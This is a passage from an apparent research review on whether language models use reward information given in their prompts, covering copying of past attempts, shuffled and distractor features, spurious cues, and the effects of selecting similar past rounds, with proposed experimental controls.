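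The 14% depends on the comparison. Changing the worst attempt's reward from the lowest to the highest raised the value from 0.360 to 0.474, an increase equal to 27% of 0.416. Reward had the larger effect on how often the best attempt was actually repeated. Showing the attempt raised the rate by 0.7 percentage points, and adding the true rewards raised it by another 1.2. These rates are low, so the exact differences may not be reliable.

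Moving the best attempt to the end of the list increased how often the model repeated it from 3.0% to 13.2% (14.9% in the paper's appendix). Moving the worst attempt to the end raised its rate only from 2.5% to 3.2%, so the model wasn't copying whatever came last. It may have used the reward, or it may have recognised the better program without it. Placing the best attempt last with a flipped reward would help to separate these explanations, but the experiment didn't include this condition.

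The model also tended to repeat the past attempts it was shown. With no past attempts in the prompt, 16.3% of its programs happened to match one of the ten attempts. With the attempts and their true rewards included, 30.5% did. Setting all the rewards to zero reduced the share only to about 27%, and an instruction to try something different left it at about 30%.

Asking the model to write a short thought before its program seems to have made it more selective. It repeated the best attempt 5.7% of the time and the worst 1.3%, compared with 3.0% and 2.5% without the thought. Again, its choices may have depended on the programs themselves rather than their rewards.

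### Shuffled and broken attempts

The attempts didn't need to be correct to be useful. On MBPP+, the average score was 0.245 with ten attempts from the model's own earlier run. It was 0.243 when Kwon and colleagues shuffled the middle lines of each program, and 0.242 when they inserted a random token that stopped the program from running. The score fell to 0.122 with attempts at a different problem and to 0.102 with random pieces of code.

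This suggests that the model was picking up useful fragments of code. A reward can't help much with that, because it applies to the whole program and doesn't show which lines are worth keeping. Once the lines are out of order, it is also unclear what the reward refers to.

The ScienceWorld results are harder to interpret. Shuffling the actions in past attempts didn't lower the score, which was −38.6 with shuffled attempts and −42.2 with the original ones. Using attempts at a different task gave −43.0, almost the same as with the model's own attempts at the right task. The comparison includes no run without past attempts, so shuffling may have done no harm only because the attempts weren't helping.

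Two further experiments show larger effects of reward. In ScienceWorld, flipped and true rewards gave indistinguishable results when written as numbers, but flipped rewards did worse when the numbers were replaced with words from "failure" to "success". On the programming problems, filling the prompt with the highest-scoring attempts worked better than filling it with the lowest-scoring ones. There the rewards affected which attempts the model saw, as they did in Monea and colleagues' filter.

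### Setting every reward to zero

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, also gave models their past attempts with numerical rewards, but found that performance dropped when they set all the rewards to zero. They tested models on creative writing, ScienceWorld and the Game of 24, in which the player has to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Over 50 attempts, GPT-4.1 solved 90% of the Game of 24 puzzles at least once, compared with 49% when it made independent attempts.

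This control has two weaknesses. The curves show the best score so far, which can rise because the attempts are more varied, even if they are no better on average. Zero is also not a neutral value. In the Game of 24, the rewards ran from 0 for "impossible" to 3 for "sure", so a history of zeros marked every step the model had tried as impossible. Removing the rewards or shuffling them among attempts would have avoided this second problem.

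The results differ on ScienceWorld, where Kwon and colleagues found that removing the rewards had almost no effect. One possible reason is that *Reward Is Enough* put each reward in the prompt next to the action that had earned it, while Kwon and colleagues gave a total for each attempt. A model can't tell from a total of 71 which of a dozen actions was useful. The models were also different, and *Reward Is Enough* alternated between instructions to try something new and to improve on the best attempts.

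In another task in *Reward Is Enough*, GPT-4.1 mini had to write the abstracts of 30 papers from their titles. The papers were published after its training data ended, so the abstracts could not have been in that data. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that appeared in the model's version. After 200 attempts, the score reached 0.59, compared with 0.44 for the best of 1,024 independent attempts.

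The title gives some clues, but the model could learn which of its guesses were right only from the reward. The gain is therefore good evidence of learning from rewards, although the score doesn't penalise extra words, so longer abstracts would also tend to score higher. A version with random rewards would show how much of the gain came from length or from simply accumulating attempts.

The experimenters also measured attention in Qwen3-32B on prompts that differed only in their reward labels. Attention heads are the components that determine how much weight the model gives to each part of the text. In 597 of the 2,048 heads, attention to an attempt correlated with its reward, while about 102 would be expected by chance. The model therefore processes the rewards, but this doesn't show how much they affect its answers.

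### Does copying explain the conflict?

Kwon and colleagues argue that models mainly imitate the attempts in the prompt. This could also explain much of what Monea and colleagues found, though that is an inference. If a model copies the attempts in its prompt, rewards should matter most when they determine which attempts are included, or when nothing else indicates the right answer.

The effect of filtering fits this explanation well. Monea and colleagues' model learned far more when they removed its wrong answers than when they left them in and marked them as wrong. Kwon and colleagues' comparison of high-scoring and low-scoring attempts also supports it. On their programming problems, the model could also get information about the right answer from the problem and the code. With the abstract labels and the unseen paper abstracts, models lacked most of that information, and the rewards seem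 to have been essential.

Two results fit less well. First, Llama failed to learn the abstract labels from a full history with true feedback, even though the feedback was the only clue. A tendency to copy may explain this too, if the many wrong answers outweighed the few right ones, but that would mean a reward isn't guaranteed to have an effect even when it is the only clue. Second, setting the rewards to zero hurt GPT-4.1's performance in the Game of 24, even though the model had produced them itself by judging each step and so could in principle have done without them.

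The experiments also differ in ways unrelated to copying. Monea and colleagues gave feedback in words, and Kwon and colleagues found that flipped rewards did more harm when feedback took that form. Monea and colleagues' models classified a new message each time, while Kwon and colleagues' models returned to the same problem. Kwon and colleagues tested no model known to have more than 100 billion parameters. A direct test of the explanation would use one model and one task, with meaningful or abstract answers, and would compare showing the rewards with using them only to select the examples.

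The weak effects of reward on programming problems have limited relevance to exploit puzzles, which contain no past choices to copy. When the arm names are arbitrary, only the rewards indicate which arm is best. GPT-5-mini was reward-sensitive on only 2 of 60 problems in Kwon and colleagues' fixed-attempt test, but it answered all of Harris and Slivkins's five-arm puzzles correctly, which it could not have done without using the rewards.

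## What do shuffled and distractor features show?

To find out which feature a model follows, the experimenter has to edit the features instead of the rewards. In the two-button example, the experimenter mostly edits the lamp, which should not affect the choices of a model that follows the number.

### Changing the history or the query

The experimenter can change the lamp colours in the history, in the query or in both. Four simple models would respond differently:

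- The number model follows the number.
- The lamp-first model follows the lamp if its colour went with reward in the history, and otherwise follows the number.
- The lamp-only model also learns from the history what the colours mean, but it can't use the number at all.
- The red-means-blue model presses blue under a red lamp, whatever the history contains.

The table shows how often each would pick the better button after a long history. Before any edit, the lamp agrees with the number in 90% of past rounds and 90% of queries.

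| Edit | Number | Lamp-first | Lamp-only | Red-means-blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Shuffle the lamps among past rounds | 100% | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Shuffle the lamps among queries | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Swap red and white in every query | 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Swap red and white in every past round | 100% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Swap red and white everywhere | 100% | 90% | 90% | 10% |

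Shuffling the lamps in the history tests whether a model can do without the lamp, while changing the lamp only in the query tests whether the model was using it. The lamp-first model can do without it, and its score rises to 100% once the lamp stops being informative. With the original history, however, the lamp determines all its choices, so its score falls to 50% when the experimenter shuffles the lamps among the queries. Someone who ran only the history test would wrongly conclude that this model had followed the number all along.

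Shuffling the history also makes the task easier. The ten-round example history has one conflict round, which favours the number by 16 to 1. Shuffling its lamp column would produce five conflict rounds on average, typically favouring the number by about 4,000 to 1. By Bayes' rule, a learner that initially believes the lamp is 20 times as likely as the number to set the odds should follow the lamp after the original history and the number after the shuffled one.

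The history test is more informative when the query is a conflict case. Given a low number and a red lamp, the lamp-first model presses blue after the original history and green after a shuffled one, so it must have learned to use the lamp from the history. The red-means-blue model presses blue after both histories.

Renaming the feature values also distinguishes these two models. Swapping the words "red" and "white" throughout the prompt doesn't affect a model that learned their meaning from the history, but the red-means-blue model falls to 10%. The same check works for the number. If a model does well with "high" and "low" but falls to chance when they are replaced with "K" and "M", it was probably relying on the words' usual associations rather than the rewards.

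The mixed model described earlier, which follows the number in 70% of its choices and the lamp in 20%, would fall from 93% to 85% with shuffled queries and to 77% with swapped ones. Shuffling has the smaller effect because it leaves about half of the lamps unchanged. Testing all four combinations of number and lamp measures the lamp's influence directly.

### Adding a feature

Suppose the room also has a fan that is on or off at random. A model should ignore the fan whether it follows the number or the lamp, so adding the fan mainly tests whether extra information distracts the model.

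In a short history, however, a random feature can look useful by chance. The probability that the fan matches the number, or its opposite, in at least nine of ten rounds is about 2%. With twenty such features, there is a 35% chance that at least one matches this closely. The experimenter should therefore check each history for accidental correlations, or use longer histories, where such close matches almost never occur.

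The fan can also agree with the number in a chosen share of rounds. This makes it a second lamp of adjustable strength:

| Agreement between fan and number | Average conflict rounds in 50 | Blue's success rate, fan on | Blue's success rate, fan off | Fan-follower's score, ordinary queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 100% |
| 90% | 5 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 90% |
| 70% | 15 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 70% |
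| 50% | 25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |

If the experimenter then shuffles the fan among the queries, a model that follows the fan scores 50% at every correlation strength, while one that follows the number still scores 100%. A model might also follow the fan only when the correlation is strong enough. Yang and colleagues found such a pattern in reinforcement learning when they varied how often a cue fit the task. The shortcut was clear when the cue fit at least 80% of the training examples and had mostly disappeared at 70% and below. They leave open whether this threshold holds for other cues. Their agents learned through changes to their weights, so a model that learns from a prompt may have a different threshold or none.

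A stronger correlation also means fewer conflict rounds, and either could explain why a model follows the fan. A history of 50 rounds with 90% agreement and one of 10 rounds with 50% agreement both contain about five conflict rounds. If the model follows the fan only after the longer history, the number of conflict rounds can't be the whole explanation.

The fan should also change about as often as the number does. In *An inductive bias for slowly changing features in human reinforcement learning*, the model that best fit people's choices had learning rates that depended on how fast a feature changed as well as on its relevance. Language models may not share this bias, but matching the pace of the two features rules it out as an explanation for the results.

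### Longer prompts

Adding a feature lengthens the prompt, which can lower the score regardless of what the feature is. *NanoKnow* (2026) describes tests of nanochat, a small language model, on two sets of factual questions. Adding a 200-word extract from a document that didn't contain the answer lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points on one set and 1.5 on the other, compared with asking the question alone.

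The fan prompt therefore needs a control with neutral filler of the same length. The experimenter could replace "fan: on" or "fan: off" with "door: shut" in every round. If the model does equally badly with this filler, the fan's connection with reward isn't causing the poor performance.

A different prompt is unlikely to remove the need for this control. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested prompting alone as a way to protect Qwen3-4B from irrelevant text. With one kind of irrelevant text, prompting raised the model's score on seven of eleven measures and lowered it on four, never by more than 4.3 points.

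### Correlated features and impossible combinations

Statisticians use shuffling to measure how much any predictor relies on a feature. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, define the permutation importance of feature j as

ν_j = average loss with feature j shuffled − average loss with the original data.

If a wrong button counts as a loss of 1, the lamp's importance is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 for a model that follows the lamp and 0 for one that follows the number.

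This measure can miss a cue that has a substitute. Suppose a bell rings whenever the lamp is red, and the model presses blue if either sign is present. When a query has both, removing the red light or the bell alone doesn't change the choice, but removing both does. Adding either one to a query with neither would also reveal the shortcut. Shuffling only the lamp in the history has a similar weakness, because the model can still learn from the bell, so cues that occur together should be shuffled together, in the same order.

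Shuffling can also produce combinations of feature values that never occur. Borgonovo and colleagues mention retired children and people who finished school before they were born. A predictor has to extrapolate in such cases, so its answers are poor evidence of how it treats ordinary cases. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that shuffling misleads when features are correlated and the learning method is flexible.

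Borgonovo and colleagues propose shuffling only the part of a feature that the other features don't predict. One version converts each feature to a normal distribution, predicts it from the others, shuffles the prediction errors, adds them back to the predictions and then reverses the conversion. The new values stay within the observed range and, under certain assumptions, keep the original correlations.

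For the lamp, the restricted method would shuffle colours separately among the high queries and the low ones. The lamp would still agree with the number 90% of the time, so a model that follows the lamp would still pick the better button 90% of the time. Its measured reliance on the lamp would be zero, even though about 18% of its choices would change. The method measures what a feature adds to the information in the others, not whether a model uses it.

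Ordinary shuffling is safe here because the lamp and the number already disagree in 10% of past rounds. It would be riskier if the features were month and temperature, because shuffling could produce a query about a very hot January in Oslo. A model might treat that query as a typo, and its choice would then be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary queries.

### Cues nobody thought to vary

An experimenter can shuffle only the features they have thought of, and models can use unexpected ones. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), language models relied on associations between a sentence's grammatical structure and its subject area. A bandit prompt could contain a similar cue by accident. For example, if it records a success as "you received a reward" and a failure as "nothing", the successful rounds have longer lines.

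*UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to search for such cues in text classification. A language model reads batches of unlabeled examples and proposes surface patterns that recur but aren't logically necessary for the task. It writes each pattern as an expression that a computer can evaluate as true or false for any text. A second language model later edits texts to test whether the pattern affects the classifier. With bandit prompts, an experimenter could use the expressions to easily check which patterns go with reward in the history, then change those patterns in the query alone.

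### Biased examples in a prompt

Researchers have tested text length as one accidental cue in prompts. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji (2025) gave five language models 16 examples of tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. They picked the longest available examples for one label and the shortest for the other. They then sorted the test items into six groups by length and compared the results with those for randomly chosen examples.

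The models did worse on test items whose length differed from that of the prompt examples with the same label. In one dataset, length predicted the label perfectly in the prompt, where examples averaged 13 words for one label and 27 for the other. It was almost no help on the test items, which averaged about 21 words for both labels.

The bias generally appeared with about eight examples and typically grew as Schoch and Ji added more, up to 32. Each added example gave the model more evidence about the task, but it also confirmed the length cue. Even a difference of about three words between the labels' average lengths produced some bias. Model size made no consistent difference within one family ranging from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The study tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether current large models would show the same bias.

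The examples alone could not rule out length as the cue, but the prompt also stated the question, for example whether both sentences meant the same thing, so the models had a reason to ignore length.

Schoch and Ji also fine-tuned models on examples with a length bias and then gave them new examples in the prompt. Randomly chosen examples largely removed the bias. When the new examples had the opposite bias, the models followed the opposite bias instead.

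Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, found spurious correlations to be only a minor problem for prompted models. They tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, along with instruction-following versions. The prompt examples came from standard datasets with known accidental correlations. Scores fell somewhat on questions from datasets without those correlations, but these questions may have been harder. Weber and colleagues therefore kept these questions and took the examples from datasets without the correlations too. This made little difference to the prompted models, while models fine-tuned for the task were much more sensitive to the change.

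Replacing the examples can reveal a correlation that a model learned from the prompt, but not one it already followed before the prompt. A correlation it already followed would lower the scores with both the original and the replacement examples, just as the red-means-blue model fails conflict cases after either history.

The two studies may disagree because the correlations they used differ in strength. Schoch and Ji made length a perfect predictor of the label, while Weber and colleagues used correlations that occur naturally in large datasets and may barely appear in a few randomly drawn examples.

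### Training a model to ignore a cue

In *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn to ignore spurious cues in its examples. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, with only 80 million parameters. The main task, Waterbirds, was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures. In the examples, 90% of waterbirds appeared on water and 90% of landbirds appeared on land. The queries included all four combinations of bird and background equally often. The researchers measured accuracy on the combination where the transformer did worst.

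A transformer trained in the ordinary way ignored its examples. It had stored the task in its weights, so it scored 87.0% with four examples and 84.8% with 512. To prevent this, the experimenters shuffled the numbers representing each picture, using a different order for every training sequence. The transformer then had to learn from the examples, and its score rose from 70.9% with four to 92.6% with 512.

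The background was a weak cue in these tests. A simple classifier could identify the bird from the numbers that represented a picture about 95% of the time, but the background only about 65%. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore created a harder version, Waterbirds-severe, by adding a strong background signal to those numbers. With 512 examples, the transformer then scored 77.5%, which rose to 90.2% when they trained it on queries in which bird and background were unrelated. GroupDRO, a standard method for handling known spurious cues, scored 86.9%.

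This success did not transfer to other cues. A transformer trained in the same way on the original Waterbirds scored 100% on Waterbirds-severe when the background matched the bird and 0% when it didn't, as would a model that follows only the background. Yet the same transformer scored 99.7% at distinguishing other pairs of bird species when there was no spurious cue. It scored only 54.4% when asked to name the background of the original pictures. Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest that it had learned to ignore one particular background signal rather than to recognise spurious cues from the examples.

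Training on many artificial tasks with different animals and spurious features helped, but with limits. The best version scored 99.1% on mismatched cases with unseen animals. With 256 examples, it scored 92.2% on the original Waterbirds but only 2.3% on Waterbirds-severe, where three conventional methods scored between 62% and 79%. It handled the added background signal until the signal reached about 40% of the average size of the numbers representing a picture.

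A language model has much more varied training, so it may not fail as abruptly. But a model that ignores the lamp could still follow the fan, or follow the lamp if every line of the prompt mentioned it in capital letters, so testing one cue at one level of prominence is not enough.

### People in tasks with irrelevant features

No published bandit experiment seems to give a language model an irrelevant feature deliberately correlated with reward. Harris and Slivkins's easier word puzzle includes irrelevant items, such as the time of day, but apparently none that were deliberately correlated with reward. Berdica and colleagues varied the reward function, which in one task depended on how readable, positive and subjective a text was.

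Song, Baah and colleagues (2022) studied a similar problem in people. In *Humans combine value learning and hypothesis testing strategically*, they asked 102 participants to build icons by choosing a colour, a shape and a texture. One, two or all three of these dimensions affected the reward. The probability of reward was 0.2 if an icon had none of the rewarding features and 0.8 if it had them all. Each game lasted 30 rounds, and afterwards the participants said which dimensions had mattered.

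People earned about 90% as much as a nearly optimal player. In games with one relevant dimension, not knowing how many mattered had no significant effect on their earnings, but it made them more likely to name an irrelevant dimension as relevant. Their earnings therefore gave little sign of these mistakes.

Participants could also leave a dimension for the computer to fill in at random, and a language model could have the same option. If the model kept setting the lamp to red at the start of each round when it could have left the colour to chance, that would suggest it was treating the lamp as relevant to the reward.

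People also seem to learn about features in stages. In *Computational mechanisms of distributed value representations and mixed learning strategies*, Farashahi and Soltani (2021) found that participants learned first about the informative feature and then about informative combinations. In *Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions*, Zhu, An and Ji (2026) describe a food task in which people tested one dimension at a time, and performed better the more they did this. Relying on a single feature early in an online run may therefore be a stage in learning rather than a lasting shortcut.

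Even people who know that a feature is irrelevant can be swayed by it. In *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026) had 504 people choose in each round between two colours drawn from a set of four. Only the colour affected the reward, and each colour's side of the screen was random. Participants knew this, and had to answer every question in a quiz about the rules correctly before starting.

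To isolate the effect of the side, Ben-Artzi and colleagues looked at rounds that offered neither of the two colours from the round before, so what people had just learned about a colour could not help them. The probability of choosing the same side again was still about 4% higher after a reward than after no reward. Another 158 people who practised on three consecutive days still showed the effect. It also appeared when the roles were reversed, so that only the side mattered.

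This test would be easy to adapt for a language model. Each round in the history would offer two of four coloured buttons, listed in random order, and the query would offer the two that were absent from the last round. The experimenter would change only the last reward. A model that had learned only about colours should make the same choice with either reward, while one that had also learned from list position would tend to choose the same position again after a reward. A general preference for the first button wouldn't affect the comparison, because it would be present with either reward.

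## What does showing the model only similar past rounds reveal?

A model with thousands of past rounds in its prompt has to work out which ones are relevant to the query. An experimenter can do part of this work in advance by keeping only the rounds whose features are close to the query's. Models often choose better with this filtering, but the improvement is weak evidence that they have learned what the rewards depend on.

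### Three ways to shorten the history

Harris and Slivkins had a practical reason to shorten the history. Their access to GPT-4 allowed prompts of about 100 to 200 rounds, and GPT-4o took 1,000 to 2,000. They tested three distance-based mitigations:

- **k-nearest** measures the distance between the query's features and those of each past round, and keeps only the rounds with the k closest sets of features.
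- **k-means** sorts all past rounds into k clusters with similar features. For each cluster, the prompt gives the average features (the centroid) and each arm's average reward.
- **k-means with k′ nearest** forms the same kind of clusters but reports only the k′ centroids closest to the query.

For numerical features, similarity was measured by straight-line distance. The prompt doesn't mention any selection or averaging, so the model receives the shortened list as if it were the whole history.

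The methods leave different amounts of work to the model. With k-nearest, the model still has to average noisy rewards. With k-means, it is given the averages but has to work out which centroids resemble the query. The combined method does the averaging and finds the similar centroids, so a model could do quite well by finding the highest reward in a short list.

### Results with numbers and films

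In the numerical puzzle with two arms, two features and 4,000 rounds, GPT-4 picked the best arm about 80–90% of the time with all three methods. When it was prompted to reason step by step first, the rate dropped to about 60–85%. The full history was too long for the prompt, so there is no score without these methods for comparison.

With five arms, five features and 1,000 rounds, GPT-4o reached about 50% with k-nearest and 60% with the combined method. Both methods did better than showing the full history, but much worse than linear regression. With k-means alone, GPT-4o did little better than the 20% expected from guessing.

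K-means and the combined method both give the model cluster averages, but the combined method also selects the clusters near the query. If GPT-4o could have selected them itself, or fitted a rule to all the averages, k-means alone should have worked much better. The combined method also used a shorter prompt, so selection may not fully explain the difference in results.

In the film recommendation task, with its 200 past rounds, linear regression earned 4.06 out of 5. The table gives the two language models' average rewards over 500 users:

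| Past rounds in the prompt | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 3.46 | 2.73 |
| 10 nearest | 3.83 | 3.86 |
| 10 clusters | 2.45 | 2.59 |
| 5 nearest of 40 clusters | 3.57 | 3.65 |

GPT-5.2 led the much smaller GPT-5-nano by 0.73 with the full history, but the two were practically equal with only the ten nearest rounds. Selecting those rounds seems to have done the part of the task at which GPT-5.2 was better, and neither model added enough to reach the regression's score. Both models did worse with ten clusters than with the full history, probably because each cluster averaged about 20 users with different tastes.

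### The room puzzle

The puzzle that Harris and Slivkins wrote in words describes a room by six features, such as the time of day and the animal in it. The model sees about 500 past rounds, with the reward of every action. The table gives the expected rewards under the easier and the harder scheme:

| Action | Easier scheme | Harder scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Pet animal | Dog 0.7, none 0.5, cat 0.4, bear 0.01 | The same, except that a cat gives 0.3 in the morning or afternoon and 0.7 in the evening or at night |
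| Leave room | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Use tool | Key 0.75, letter opener 0.6, hammer 0.45, none 0.2 | 0.9 for a key with a chest on the table, otherwise 0.4; 0.1 if there is a bear |
| Eat food | Cake 0.8, apple 0.6, none 0.3, nut 0.2 | Cake 0.8, apple 0.6, none 0.5, nut 0.2; always 0.5 if there is a bear |
| Press button | Green 0.89, yellow 0.62, orange 0.39, red 0.27 | 0.9 for green in the morning, yellow in the afternoon, orange in the evening or red at night, otherwise 0.25; 0.1 if there is a bear |

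Linear regression picked the best action 70% of the time under the harder scheme, although the rewards are not linear. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o stayed below 70% in every set-up. Some of the mitigations helped a little.

The distance measure is one likely reason. Words have no straight-line distance, so Harris and Slivkins used Hamming distance, which counts the features that differ and treats every mismatch equally. Suppose the query has a green button in the morning and no bear, so pressing the button has an expected reward of 0.9. A past round that differs only in having a bear is at distance 1, but its expected reward for pressing the button is 0.1. A round that differs only in its table item, tool and food is at distance 3, but its expected reward is still 0.9.

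The same problem occurs under the easier scheme, where the time of day and the table item are irrelevant. A round that differs from the query in both has the same expected rewards but is at distance 2, while a round with a bear instead of a dog is at distance 1, even though its reward for petting the animal is 0.01 instead of 0.7. If every feature has the same number of values and those values are equally common, two thirds of the rounds at distance 1 differ from the query in a relevant feature.

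Selecting neighbours also discards useful data. Under the easier scheme, the reward for eating depends only on the food. If the four food values are equally common, about 125 of the 500 rounds have cake, and averaging their rewards estimates the reward for eating cake to within about 0.04. Averaging ten neighbours' rewards would estimate it only to within about 0.13, even if all ten had cake. Regression can use all 125 rounds, including those that differ from the query in other ways.

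### What the selection does for the model

In the two-button example, showing only similar rounds can remove the difference between following the number and following the lamp. In a history of 100 rounds, about five will match a query with a low number and a red lamp, which is a conflict case. If the prompt contains only those five, green is rewarded in most of them, and a chooser that ignored both features and counted rewards would find green ahead 97% of the time.

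A model that follows the lamp would press green too, because green was rewarded under red lamps in the rounds it was shown. Selecting similar rounds has turned a conflict case into an easy one. It has also removed the evidence about which feature matters. Neither the number nor the lamp changes from round to round, so no learner could work out the intended rule from this prompt.

Simple averaging, which doesn't require learning a linear rule, might also explain the scores of 80–90% in the numerical puzzle. With 4,000 rounds and two features, each on a scale from −1 to 1, the 20 nearest rounds usually lie within about 0.08 of the query, so their expected rewards are almost the same as the query's. By a rough calculation, a method that averages each arm's rewards over the nearest rounds and takes the arm with the higher average would pick the better arm 64% of the time with one neighbour, 81%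 with ten and 86% with twenty.

The figure for one neighbour also shows that copying the best arm of the single most similar round can't explain GPT-4's results after k-nearest, because the noise is too large. Copying the best arm of the nearest centroid could explain the results after clustering. If 4,000 rounds form 40 clusters, each centroid averages about 100 rounds, which cuts the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.1, so its best arm is usually the right answer.

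A shorter prompt can also help by itself. Monea and colleagues' model did much better with a random tenth of its past rounds than with all of them. If a model improves when shown only the k-nearest rounds, the improvement could therefore come partly from having less text to process.

### How irrelevant features spoil the selection

When some features are irrelevant, the nearest rounds may not be the most useful ones. Write the squared distance between the query x and a past round x′ as

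D² = Σ (x_j − x′_j)² over relevant features + Σ (x_j − x′_j)² over irrelevant features.

If every feature is uniform between −1 and 1, each one contributes 2/3 to the expected squared distance between two rounds. With two relevant features and eight irrelevant ones, only 20% of that expected squared distance comes from features that affect the reward.

The choice of features used to measure distance has a large effect on which rounds are selected. If the experimenter picks the ten nearest of 4,000 rounds using only the two relevant features, those rounds typically lie about 0.04 from the query on those features. If the distance uses all ten features, the selected rounds typically lie about 0.4 away on the two relevant ones (ignoring the edges of the range), which is still closer than the roughly 1.15 that random selection gives.

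Units can have the same effect. If the screen's number ran from 0 to 1 and the lamp's brightness from 0 to 100, brightness would almost entirely determine which past rounds were selected. Harris and Slivkins avoided this in the numerical puzzle by giving all features the same range.

A language model may also have trouble with extra features even when they don't obscure the useful information. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 whole tables of labelled data in one prompt, without tools, and asked it to label new rows. They expanded simple two-feature tasks into tables of up to 64 columns, each a mixture of the original two features. The wider tables contained the same information as the originals. Nearest-neighbour methods did as well as before or better, while Claude's accuracy fell sharply. Showing only similar rounds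 reduces the number of rows but keeps every column, so it wouldn't remove this difficulty.

Across 20 tasks with only two features, Claude's answers matched those of a Gaussian process, which predicts from nearby points, on 91.6% of the test points, and matched the label of the single nearest example on 91.0%. A model may therefore choose by similarity even when it is given the full history. On real tables with more features, none of 252 standard models agreed with Claude on more than 64.8% of its predictions, so similarity doesn't seem to explain its behaviour there.

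### Controls for the selection

Several controls could separate the model's contribution from that of the selection. In the lamp example, they give different results for three simple choosers. One presses the button that paid more often after the query's number, another presses the one that paid more often under the query's lamp colour, and the third ignores the features and presses the one that paid more often overall. The table shows how often each picks the better button in conflict cases, if the prompt contains many rounds of the stated kind:

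| Past rounds in the prompt | Follows the number | Follows the lamp | Counts rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Same number and same lamp as the query | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same number as the query | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same lamp as the query | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Selecting past rounds by all features, as is usual, can't distinguish the three choosers, and neither can selecting them by the relevant feature. Comparing the two does show how much the irrelevant features worsen the matches. The most informative prompt contains rounds selected by the irrelevant lamp colour alone. In red-lamp rounds, most numbers are high and blue is usually rewarded, so a model that counts rewards or follows the lamp will wrongly press blue when the number is low. Only a model that uses the number will press green. The prompt must include enough low-number rounds for this test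 to work, since they make up only one in ten red-lamp rounds.

Comparing the selected rounds with a random sample of the same size controls for prompt length. If the model improves as much with random rounds as with similar ones, similarity did not cause the improvement. But a small random sample may contain too few conflict rounds (ten random rounds contain one on average), so a poor score could come from missing evidence.

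The most direct control uses the same selected rounds without a model. For each query, the experimenter computes each arm's average reward over those rounds and picks the arm with the highest average. If this scores as well as the language model, the selection is enough to explain the model's score. The experimenter should also compare individual choices, because two methods can have the same score but err on different queries. A simpler version copies the best arm of the nearest round. *REGENT* (2024) uses such an agent, called Retrieve and Play, which finds the most similar past state and repeats the action taken there.

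Shuffling the rewards among the selected rounds tests whether the model's choice depends on which rewards go with which round. Each round's rewards move together to another selected round, so every arm keeps its average. A model that only counts each arm's rewards will make the same choice, but one that copies the nearest round or fits a rule to the features may choose differently. Swapping the rewards between arms would show whether the model uses the selected rounds' rewards at all.

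A further test would give the model neighbours that all favour the wrong arm but show a clear trend. Suppose blue's average reward is 0.4 lower than green's when the screen shows 30, 0.2 lower at 40 and 0.1 lower at 45. For a query of 60, averaging and copying both pick green, but a model that extrapolates the trend should pick blue.

No one seems to have published results from these controls in a bandit task. Harris and Slivkins compared the selected history with the full history, where that fitted, and with linear regression. Neither comparison shows how well the selected rounds would have worked without a model.

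Berdica and colleagues tested a distance-based method without a language model in online bandits, although it used all past rounds. The method, a Gaussian process, predicts a reward from similar combinations of features and arm. On the linear numerical task, its regret was 199.8, compared with 36.6 for LinUCB. Similarity alone is therefore not always enough, and a language model that did well on such a task with the full history would have to be using more than similarity.

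### The same neighbours without a model

Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026) ran the most important of these controls outside bandits, in *Beyond the Vote*. They used 19 tables of labelled data on subjects such as health, finance and phishing websites. For each new row, they found the eight most similar labelled rows and gave them to four language models. They also predicted the label by a vote among the same eight rows, with closer rows counting more.

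The vote was right 85.50% of the time. The best language model, Gemma 3 27B, scored 85.26%, and the others were 1.9 to 3.5 percentage points behind the vote. Gemma wasn't simply reproducing the vote, since it was right where the vote was wrong on about 3.2% of rows and wrong where the vote was right on about 3.4%.

Wang and colleagues also varied how many rows they could choose the eight neighbours from. With only 16 rows, the vote scored 72.81% and Gemma 72.73%. With all the rows, the vote gained 12.7 points and Gemma 12.5. The vote uses no language model, yet it gained almost exactly as much as Gemma. Anyone who had tested only Gemma might have thought that it was learning from better examples.

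The distance measure mattered even more. In a separate comparison, choosing neighbours by the similarity of text embeddings instead of the original features lowered the vote's accuracy by 15.9 points. Neither language model could make up for the poorly chosen neighbours, as accuracy fell by 15.7 points for Gemma 3 12B and 24.2 for Qwen3-8B.

When the neighbours disagreed, with at most four of the eight sharing a label, three of the four language models beat the vote, Gemma 3 27B by 3.6 points. Gemma's lead was 8.1 points when the neighbours were also among the closest, but all four models did worse than the vote when the neighbours were far away. When five to seven neighbours agreed, the vote beat every model.

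A bandit test could use this pattern by focusing on queries where the similar past rounds disagree, or agree on the wrong arm. Only these queries can show whether the model adds anything to the selection of rounds. If most of the rounds already favour the right arm, a correct choice is uninformative.

The result may not apply directly to bandits. The labels were fixed answers, not noisy rewards for several arms. The prompt also said the examples were the most similar ones and listed them in order, which Harris and Slivkins did not do. The models had at most 32 billion parameters and had to answer with a single number, without reasoning, so a frontier model that can reason at length may well add more.

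### Copying the closest example

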